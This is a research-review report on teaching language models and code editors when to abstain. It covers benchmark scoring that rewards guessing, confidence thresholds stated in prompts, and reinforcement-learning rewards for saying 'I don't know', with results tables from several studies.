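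The adjustable rule works only if its estimates are good. In one comparison by Fu and colleagues, a fixed threshold of 50% had an F1 score of 81, while the adjustable rule scored 70 because its estimates of need were poorly calibrated. A model trained directly on rewards doesn't need these estimates, so it avoids this source of error but is harder to adjust.

Adjustment matters because people disagree about how much they want to see. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, found that some users called a model too aggressive while others thought it wasn't bold enough. The company objects to judging a model by its acceptance rate, because a builder can raise that rate just by offering less. When Cognition trained its own model, it kept the frequency of suggestions constant and aimed to increase the total amount of code that users accept. It reports that the new version wrote 54% more characters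 per suggestion on average, with no change in the acceptance rate.

Cursor makes fewer suggestions to reduce the time programmers spend on ones they reject, while Cognition makes longer suggestions to reduce the typing that remains. Holding the frequency of suggestions constant makes sense if most are already worth reading, but it prevents the model from learning to offer nothing when they aren't. Cognition lets users make part of this choice by selecting a level of "aggression" in the editor's settings.

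GitHub is adding a similar option by including the programmer's preferred frequency and size of suggestions in its model's input. One could train such a model by picking a different threshold *t* for each training case, including it in the input, and rewarding an accepted suggestion with 1 − *t* and a rejected one with −*t*. The same model could then show a suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance to a programmer who had chosen a threshold of 20%, and withhold it from one who had chosen 50%.

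## Telling a language model what a mistake costs

A chatbot can respond to a question with an answer or with "I don't know". A builder who cannot retrain the model can still include a threshold in the question and let the model decide whether to answer. This works only if the model follows the instruction, and most models researchers have tested do so poorly.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. A hallucination here is a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know". OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model that does not know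 someone's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero.

This affects which models look best. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the test first without mentioning scoring, then with an instruction to make a best guess.

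| Instruction | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| None | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Make a best guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Make a best guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of even a tenth of a point per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would rank first.

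Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. They argue that adding a separate test for hallucinations is not enough, because developers choose their data and methods to raise scores on the main tests.

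Kalai and colleagues also explain where the errors come from. A language model first learns to predict text. It can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often the model will encounter facts it has never seen. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that if 20% of birthdays appear only once, a well-calibrated model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage, even if the training text contains no errors. Later training can teach the model to say it doesn't know, but this lowers its accuracy.

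### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target to existing tests. Each question includes an instruction for the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t* / (1 − *t*). For a target of 75%, a mistake loses three points. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty as two, but its formula gives three, as does the *Nature* version.) The *Nature* version mostly uses an equivalent rule that gives 0.75 points for declining to answer and none for a mistake.

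Exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, but telling a language model about the deduction is new. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers rarely will score best at some penalties and one that answers often will score best at others. When the penalty is stated in the question, a single model can do best at every penalty by changing how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at several penalties, without asking the model for a confidence figure.

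The table shows this at a penalty of zero. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini. It answered about 62% more of the questions than before. Assuming its other answers did not change, only about 9% of these extra answers were right, so most of the answers it had previously withheld would have been wrong. By comparison, 43% of the answers it gave without being told to guess were right.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether a stated penalty would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice. If a model judged its own two answers inconsistent, the system replaced them with "I don't know".

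| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With safeguard | Score, penalty of 1 stated | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard based on accuracy alone but keep it based on the penalised score. Kalai and colleagues report that the safeguard also helps slightly when the question tells the model to guess. But there they used a different procedure, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains, so the result does not show that abstaining has no downside.

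### Objections and replies

Changing the tests might not change the models. The safeguard experiment shows what a penalty would reward, but not how developers would respond. Kalai and colleagues reply that test scores already guide the choice of training data and methods. The change they want has begun in at least one prominent ranking. Artificial Analysis' main index of model ability now combines nine tests, one of which deducts points for wrong answers, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Scores on that test have risen a lot, but models have improved at most things over the same period, so this is weak evidence that the scoring caused the rise.

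A second difficulty is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model could follow a 75% target in a test and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. Such tests could also measure whether a model takes more care with high-stakes questions without being told to, for example whether it is more careful about a lift's weight limit than about an acronym. The test's designer would have to decide how harmful each mistake is, and designers may disagree. A stated target avoids that disagreement, even if the number is arbitrary.

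Better knowledge and web search reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Some questions have no answer that anyone can find, and a model that searches without success still gains by guessing if mistakes aren't penalized.

Questions with no single right answer are harder to handle. For a request such as "write a biography", Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. Under the strict rule, one or two doubtful claims could require the model to write nothing. Scoring each claim separately, as the filters for long answers do, avoids this.

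A grader who sees only the question and the answer can't tell when an answer to an ambiguous question misses what the person meant. For example, someone might ask about phones, meaning landlines, and get an answer about mobiles. The best reply might be to ask which kind they mean, but a scheme with only "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" gives no credit for that, or for a vague but true answer such as "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy" but defend it as an improvement on two categories. For a request that depends on taste, such as a name for a cat, there may be no probability of being right to compare with a threshold.

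### RiskEval

Even a well-designed penalty is useful only if models respond to it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using a method called RiskEval. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a mistake lost an amount that varied from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and at 100 only if it is at least 99% confident. Ten models answered graduate-level science questions, school mathematics problems, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions.

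The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence hardly changed, so higher confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then made the decision for the model, counting its answer only if its stated confidence met the threshold. The next table gives results for half of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above and scaled for penalty size.

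| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with an outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | −0.842 | −0.185 |

The outside threshold improved the score of all ten models, but all still scored below zero, the score a program would get by replying "I don't know" to every question. The models were so overconfident on HLE that many wrong answers still passed the threshold. Much of the improvement may therefore come from answering fewer questions rather than from choosing well which ones to answer.

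Overconfidence also makes another of the study's measures harder to interpret, the share of decisions justified by the model's own stated confidence. A model whose stated confidence is 99% for every answer can answer everything and still match the rule for most penalties.

The larger models in the *Nature* study did respond to a stated rule. As the target rose, they abstained more in all comparisons but one, though still not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they too would have done better to decline every question.

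The wording may explain some of the difference between the studies, since Kalai and colleagues mostly offered a reward for abstaining and RiskEval a penalty for mistakes. But Kalai and colleagues also tried the penalty wording on a small scale and found similar performance, so the choice of models and questions probably matters too. RiskEval mostly used smaller or cheaper models from 2025, and its results may not hold for the newest ones.

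### Permission to abstain and obedience to a threshold

Mentioning a penalty in a prompt also implies that the model may abstain. If the model then abstains more, the increase may come from that permission alone, whatever the size of the penalty. The ten suggestions from the start of the report, with confidence from 20% to 95%, show why a single abstention rate isn't enough to determine whether the size had an effect.

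| Stated threshold | Answers from a model that obeys it | Answers from a model that always gives only its surest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The two models behave identically at the 90% threshold, but at 50% the second withholds five answers that it should give. An evaluator who tested only the strictest threshold would conclude that both models follow it.

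Moon (2026) separated the two effects in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training. Each version answered short factual questions with no rule or with a stated threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. Half of the prompts also included an instruction to reply only with the answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

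| | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect on abstention, even when the prompt stated no rule. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect, and without the line it slightly reduced abstention. Other changes in wording also had more effect than changing the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

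A model with a constant abstention rate may still be following the instruction. If it gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, it should decline them at every threshold. But Moon found that, without the extra line, the average model declined 13.5% of questions at one threshold and then answered them at a stricter one. For one model the figure was 40%. No fixed level of confidence could justify those decisions, though the experiment could not rule out that a threshold in the prompt itself changes a model's confidence.

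Poor confidence estimates seem to be only part of the problem. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If that probability was 70%, the model should answer when the threshold was 50% and abstain when it was 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Some of them still relied partly on their own view of the answer, so failure to apply the rule may not fully explain the low average.

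Two larger models did better in this test of applying a threshold to a given number. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers to ordinary questions, with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only about three percentage points. The models Moon tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and the *Nature* results suggest that leading models are more responsive.

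### Splitting the decision into steps

If a model can't reliably answer, judge its confidence and apply a threshold all at once, a builder can separate these steps. Wu and colleagues (2025), whose work Moon summarises, found that leading models made better choices when the prompts split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. The last step is simple arithmetic, so ordinary code can do it:

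1. Ask the model for its best answer and tell it not to abstain.
2. Ask separately how likely the answer is to be right, and correct that estimate using questions with known answers.
3. Show the answer if the corrected figure is above the threshold, and otherwise reply "I don't know".

Moon tried this with P(True) as the estimate in step 2. The table compares this method with the prompt that included the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 versions.

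| Threshold | Answered, prompt only | Right when answered | Answered, outside threshold | Right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Coverage now necessarily falls as the threshold rises. The benefit was clear at 50%, where the model withheld many answers worth giving when it had only the prompt. At 75% the two methods scored about the same.

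The correction in step 2 is the weak point. Moon fitted it for this comparison using questions from the same sets as the test. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the system answered too often and, at a threshold of 75%, scored worse than always abstaining. The reverse worked better because the system then erred toward abstaining. A builder therefore needs questions with checked answers that resemble those users will ask. For one model in Moon's study, 100 such questions were too few to beat constant abstention at 75%, but 200 were enough.

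The method also needs an extra query for every answer, which makes the user wait longer. But the builder can change the threshold without testing a new prompt.

### I-CALM

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model decide whether to answer within a single prompt. The prompt asks the model for its confidence, states the points for each outcome, and adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main experiment, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected score when *p* − (1 − *p*) is above 0.4, so the implied threshold is 70%.

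After each "I don't know", the researchers made the model give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld an error or a right answer. The next table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, and the last column scores them using the prompt's point values.

| Method | Answered | Wrong when answered | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
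| Outside threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.34 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | – | 0.40 |

With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and kept 81% of its right ones, which is far better than random abstention. But the prompt's scoring implied that it should answer only when it had more than a 70% chance of being right, and only 64.5% of the answers it gave were right. Under that scoring, it would have scored higher by always saying "I don't know".

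The simple instruction earned the most points here because it made the model much more cautious. But if "I don't know" earned no points, the instruction and I-CALM would both average about 0.16 points, below the outside threshold's 0.20. Zong and colleagues set that threshold to answer the same share of questions as I-CALM, and a builder could choose a stricter one.

The instruction's effect also varied widely between models. Llama 3 8B, an older open model, answered only 0.2% of questions when told that it could say "I don't know". I-CALM avoided that collapse, and on both Llama and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it was better than the outside threshold at selecting which answers to withhold. Across the three models, it scored 28.7% higher on how well abstentions targeted errors than the best alternative with the same coverage.

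In experiments with parts of the prompt, the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect. Asking for confidence helped prevent the model from abstaining indiscriminately, and the principles further focused its abstentions on likely errors. I-CALM is therefore a reasonable option for a builder who can change only the prompt, but the model does not reliably follow the confidence threshold implied by the stated points.

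### Where leading models stand

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions across 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer scores zero, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Net scores range from −100 to 100. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and that Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13.

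The leading scores are now much higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised question set introduced in October 2026, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. The next table shows this share for Fable 5.2 and for two earlier models from the previous standings, *AA-Omniscience*.

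| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy at the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the higher net score, 33. The penalty therefore changed the ranking, as Kalai and colleagues said it would. The revised set leaves out questions that had become too easy. This lowers most models' scores, so the gap between the two Claude models probably understates the improvement.

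Most of that improvement came from answering more questions correctly, since the share of questions without a full answer stayed at 9%. When Fable 5.2 does not give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one in about 12 cases out of 21. These wrong answers do little harm to its score when each one loses one point. With the same answers, its net score would fall to 43 under a three-point penalty and to −29 under the nine-point penalty that goes with a 90% target.

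Google's Gemini 4 models are much more cautious. Artificial Analysis calculates a hallucination rate by taking the questions a model didn't answer correctly and finding the share it answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, compared with about 57% for Fable 5.2. But LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third with 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining almost everything. For example, a model that answered 10 of 100 questions correctly, answered four wrongly and declined the rest would have a rate of about 4% but a net score of only 6.

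Every question in these tests has an answer, so they don't measure how a model handles a question that nobody could answer, such as one with a false premise or missing information. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), tests whether models recognise such flaws, and reports in its subtitle that reasoning models "fail on unanswerable questions". That finding predates Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, but a high score on AA-Omniscience is not evidence that either model has overcome the problem.

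## Training a language model to say it does not know

Models often ignore a penalty stated in the prompt, but a developer who controls the model can apply the penalty during training instead. The model responds to questions whose correct answers are known, a checker marks each response as right, wrong or abstained, and reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring responses more likely. This is much like how code editors' models are trained on accepted and rejected suggestions, except that the reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on whether someone accepts it.

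### Three rewards and the thresholds they imply

Training usually rewards only right answers, which encourages guessing, as most tests do. If wrong answers score lower than abstentions, the model does better by abstaining when its chance of being right is below a certain threshold. When a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 91% for 10. Some developers instead give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *c* for abstaining, which makes the threshold *c*.

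During training, the model typically attempts each question several times, and the training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. Attempts with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. The last three columns show how far the reward for each kind of response is above or below the average in an example with eight attempts.

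| Attempts | Penalty | Average reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstained | 1 | −0.50 | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 right, 2 wrong, 2 abstained | 1 | +0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 4 right, 2 wrong, 2 abstained | 3 | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −2.75 |

The model usually answers the first question wrong, so abstaining scores above average and training makes it more likely. The model answers the second question correctly two thirds of the time. There, training makes abstaining less likely if a wrong answer loses 1 point, but more likely if it loses 3.

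A model can be trained to say it does not know without labels marking which questions are too hard for it. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried adding such labels. They had a model attempt each training question 256 times, marked the questions it never got right, and rewarded it for abstaining on those. This version scored lower than the three-reward version without labels, and they suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

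The comparison can teach a model to abstain only if some attempts abstain and others answer. Terven and colleagues consider a rule that scores a right answer 1 − *t* and a wrong answer −*t*, and point out that when every attempt is an answer, changing the threshold *t* shifts all the rewards equally. Subtracting the average reward then cancels the shift. A model that never abstains at the start of training may therefore never learn to, which is a good reason to invite "I don't know" in the training prompt.

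### Two ways training collapses

Training can push the abstention rate to zero or to 100%, and then have trouble moving it back.

Accuracy often rises as a model stops abstaining, so training can seem to be going well when the model is learning never to abstain. The warning sign is that the share of wrong answers stays high. This normally happens when only right answers are rewarded, but it can also happen late in a run with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that set the reward for abstaining according to the model's current success rate. A model with 4 billion parameters came to abstain on about 30% of its attempts at mathematics problems, but around step 850 that share abruptly dropped below 0.5%. By the end of the run, about 57% of its attempts were wrong.

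When a model is learning to always abstain, its right and wrong answers both disappear and its average reward settles at the reward for abstaining. If that reward is 0.8, the flat line can be mistaken for good performance. Arora and colleagues showed that an agent can collapse into always abstaining or never abstaining, using a maze where it could try to reach a goal worth 1 point or walk to a nearby safe square. With one standard training method, the agent stopped using the safe square when that square was worth 0.1 and stopped trying for the goal when the square was worth 0.3 or more.

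Early in training, a model often fails, so abstaining brings a higher reward on most questions. Once it abstains almost everywhere, it has few chances to discover that it could do better by answering. If it abstains 99.9% of the time and makes eight attempts at each question, fewer than 1% of questions receive even one answer, and training has nothing to compare on the rest. Arora and colleagues proved that the expected adjustment shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the other outcomes. Rewarding the agent for more varied actions did not solve the problem.

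A sharp rise in abstention can also be temporary. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10. The model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at step 80 but on only 10% by step 300, when it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. A builder who tracks easy and hard questions separately can tell a temporary rise from a collapse.

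Sometimes abstaining on everything is close to the right policy. With the same penalty of 10, a model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on medical exam questions abstained on 99.6% of them. Answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 91%, and none of their medical models was right more than 87% of the time on the questions it chose to answer. That 87% is an average, so the chance could still have been above 91% on some questions, and these results do not rule out that the model had collapsed into abstaining regardless of the question.

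An unreliable checker can also teach a model to decline too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked answers with a simple rule, the trained model declined about 96% of questions and got practically none right. The rule probably rejected right answers in unexpected wording. If an answer should be worth giving at a 50% chance of being right, a checker that rejects a third of right answers raises that threshold to 75%. If it rejects half, no answer is worth giving. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses that a computer had marked by matching text, and found 40 right answers that it had marked wrong. They did not choose the responses to be representative, so the usual error rate may be lower.

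Arora and colleagues prevent the collapse by replacing the average reward with a different quantity to maximise:

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(probability of no error)

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so a rare success has much more influence on training. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and, of 32 attempts, one succeeds, one fails and 30 abstain. Ordinary training rewards the success 2.5 times as much as each abstention. With the settings used for the language models, the new method gives it 25 times as much weight. A model with 1.7 billion parameters that had collapsed under ordinary training at *c* = 0.4 answered correctly 21% of the time and abstained 58% of the time with this method.

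The new formula also changes when the model should attempt a question. If an attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the model should still always try when *p* is at least *c*. When *p* is lower, it should try in a share (1 − *c*) / (1 − *p*) of cases, rather than never. With *c* at 0.8 and a 50% chance of success, it should try 40% of the time, so 20% of its responses would be wrong. A builder who uses this formula therefore accepts some extra errors in return for more stable training.

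### Errors avoided and right answers lost

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model, on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. They tried three rewards for abstaining and a two-valued reward that treated abstaining as a mistake.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
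| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

With the reward for abstaining raised from −1 to 0, the model gave 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Averaged over this set and three others, it gave 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones. The change is therefore worthwhile unless a wrong answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

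Wei and colleagues concluded that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they ranked the models with a score that also gives abstentions 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 points per 100 questions, compared with 49.2 for the model trained with a reward of 0. The right training reward depends on how much abstaining is worth in the setting where people will use the model.

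Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, for each of five penalties, with these results on 2,538 competition mathematics problems:

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
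| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer removes almost half of the errors and loses less than one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 loses 19 right answers per 100 problems and avoids only 2.5 wrong ones, so nearly eight right answers are lost for each error avoided. That is reasonable if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but not if the builder chose 10 only to be on the safe side.

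Mohamadi and colleagues tested the model trained with no penalty on the problems each cautious model usually declined, to see what the cautious models had given up. It solved only 34% of those that the penalty-1 model declined, compared with 88.5% of all problems, so those abstentions were well chosen. The unpenalised model solved 75% of those that the penalty-10 model declined. Abstaining still made sense at that penalty, because 75% is below the 91% threshold, but a user would have lost three right answers for every error avoided. Some abstentions are harder to defend, such as those of the penalty-10 model for logic puzzles, which abstained in 72% of its attempts at one puzzle that the unpenalised model solved every time.

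The model loses more of its right answers when it knows little about the subject. On the medical questions, training with a penalty of 5 points for each wrong answer reduced wrong answers from 50 per 100 to about one, but right answers also fell from 50 to six. With the same penalty used for scoring, the model earned 1.6 points per 100 questions, barely more than it would have earned by declining them all.

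Arora and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion parameters on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. At the most cautious setting, where the reward for abstaining (*c*) was 0.8, the share of wrong answers fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At most 20.9% were right before, so at most 17.8% were right afterwards, and about a third of the answers the model still gave were wrong. It would have scored higher by declining every problem. The setting made the model far more careful, but did not make it answer only when it was at least 80% likely to be right.

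Rewarding caution can also increase success. Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where opening a mine ends the game and running out of turns without opening one counts as a safe fallback. Giving the fallback half a point raised the share of games won from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut losses from 17.0% to 6.0%. They suggest that learning to stay safe led the model to positions from which it could win more easily. An assistant that takes many steps might benefit in the same way, but one that answers a single question has no later steps in which to benefit.

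### Transfer to unfamiliar questions

A model may learn to abstain on one kind of question without learning to judge its chances on another. R-Tuning, an older supervised method, trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it failed in an earlier test. When Wei and colleagues trained a model this way on CRAG and then gave it school mathematics problems, it declined 91% of them and solved 2%. Before this training, it had solved 83%. When they instead used reinforcement learning with three rewards on the same CRAG questions, the model solved 85% of the mathematics problems and declined 3%.

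The same models did less well on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Each right answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point. Two models, each tested with and without retrieved documents, scored between −51 and −69 per 100 questions before training and between −0.6 and −7.7 after it. Declining every question would have scored 0, which is still slightly better.

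In medicine, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on short recall questions and tested it on long descriptions of patients. With a penalty of 2, the model answered 21% of the recall questions and got 75.5% of those right. It answered 26% of the questions with patient descriptions and got 72.8% of those right. Both accuracies are above the 67% threshold. This is a milder test than going from facts to mathematics, because the two sets share a subject and a multiple-choice format.

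Arora and colleagues tried a bigger change by testing the model trained on mathematics on AbstentionBench, which mixes flawed questions with sound ones. Its F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.47 at a low level of caution to 0.68 at the highest. A standard chat version of a similar model scored 0.59. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because 45% of the questions were flawed, so a model that declined every question would score about 0.62 on the pooled set. The benchmark also counts declining a hard but answerable question as an error, although this training teaches the model to do so.

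### One model or several

A developer who expects the penalty for a mistake to vary has three main options: keep one model and apply a threshold outside it, train one model to adjust to a stated penalty, or train a separate model for each penalty.

Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B and short factual questions to compare training the answering model with applying thresholds outside it. They trained the answering model 12 times, with three runs for each of four variants. For the alternative, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a second copy as a filter that estimates whether an answer to a question is right. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. At threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, and scores are per 100 questions. TriviaQA resembles the training questions, and NQ-Open is a different set.

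| System | Answered, TriviaQA | Wrong when answered | Score | Answered, NQ-Open | Wrong when answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Best variant of the trained model | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Original model's confidence, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Trained filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |

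The filter answered more TriviaQA questions than the best trained model and made fewer mistakes. It also took less time to train, about 38 minutes compared with about two hours, but it adds a checking step to every answer. On NQ-Open, however, every system did worse than always abstaining.

The comparison is weak evidence against training the answering model. Terven and colleagues trained it on only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the filter, and results varied so much between runs that they could not tell whether any of the changes they tried had helped. Wei and colleagues got large gains with different questions and a better checker.

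Two studies on mathematics provide evidence for training the model to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separate models with a single model that had learned to state calibrated confidence. They showed the single model's answers only when its confidence was above the threshold for each penalty. The two approaches scored similarly at a penalty of 1, but at a penalty of 10 the separate model scored 35 points per 100 problems and the confidence method 17. Part of the gap comes from poor calibration. The researchers did not recalibrate the stated confidence, and lowering the threshold from 91% to 83% would have raised the score from 17 to 23. They also used the same problems to choose which version of each model to keep and to report results, so all the scores may be somewhat high.

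Arora and colleagues also got more right answers for the same number of errors than with a threshold on stated confidence. Their smaller confidence model had learned to state only 0%, 10% or 20% on the training problems, which gives a threshold few levels to separate. Neither study tested a filter like the one that did well on TriviaQA. Mathematics may also suit trained abstention better, because a model can detect partway through a solution that it is stuck, which is impossible for a filter given only the final answer.

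The evidence conflicts most over whether one model can learn to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with a stated penalty that varied from question to question. Changing the penalty moved the model's abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with a range of 34 points across separate models trained with different fixed penalties. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the varying ones, did slightly better than the model told the penalty. That makes sense if the model mostly ignores the stated penalty, since the varying penalties then have the same average effect as a fixed one. In experiments by Terven and colleagues, raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by about 2 percentage points, whether or not the training reward had depended on the threshold.

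The single model trained by Arora and colleagues did respond strongly to its five levels of caution. These were written as sentences, ranging from an instruction to "always attempt an answer" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". Sentences may be easier for a model to act on than a number, but these are also instructions, so some of the effect could be ordinary instruction-following. The wording alone was not enough, because the models that lost their ability to abstain under the adjustable reward had the same five sentences. Other differences could matter too, such as the new formula, a longer training run and 32 attempts per question instead of eight. No experiment has separated these causes, and Arora and colleagues did not train a separate model for each level for comparison.

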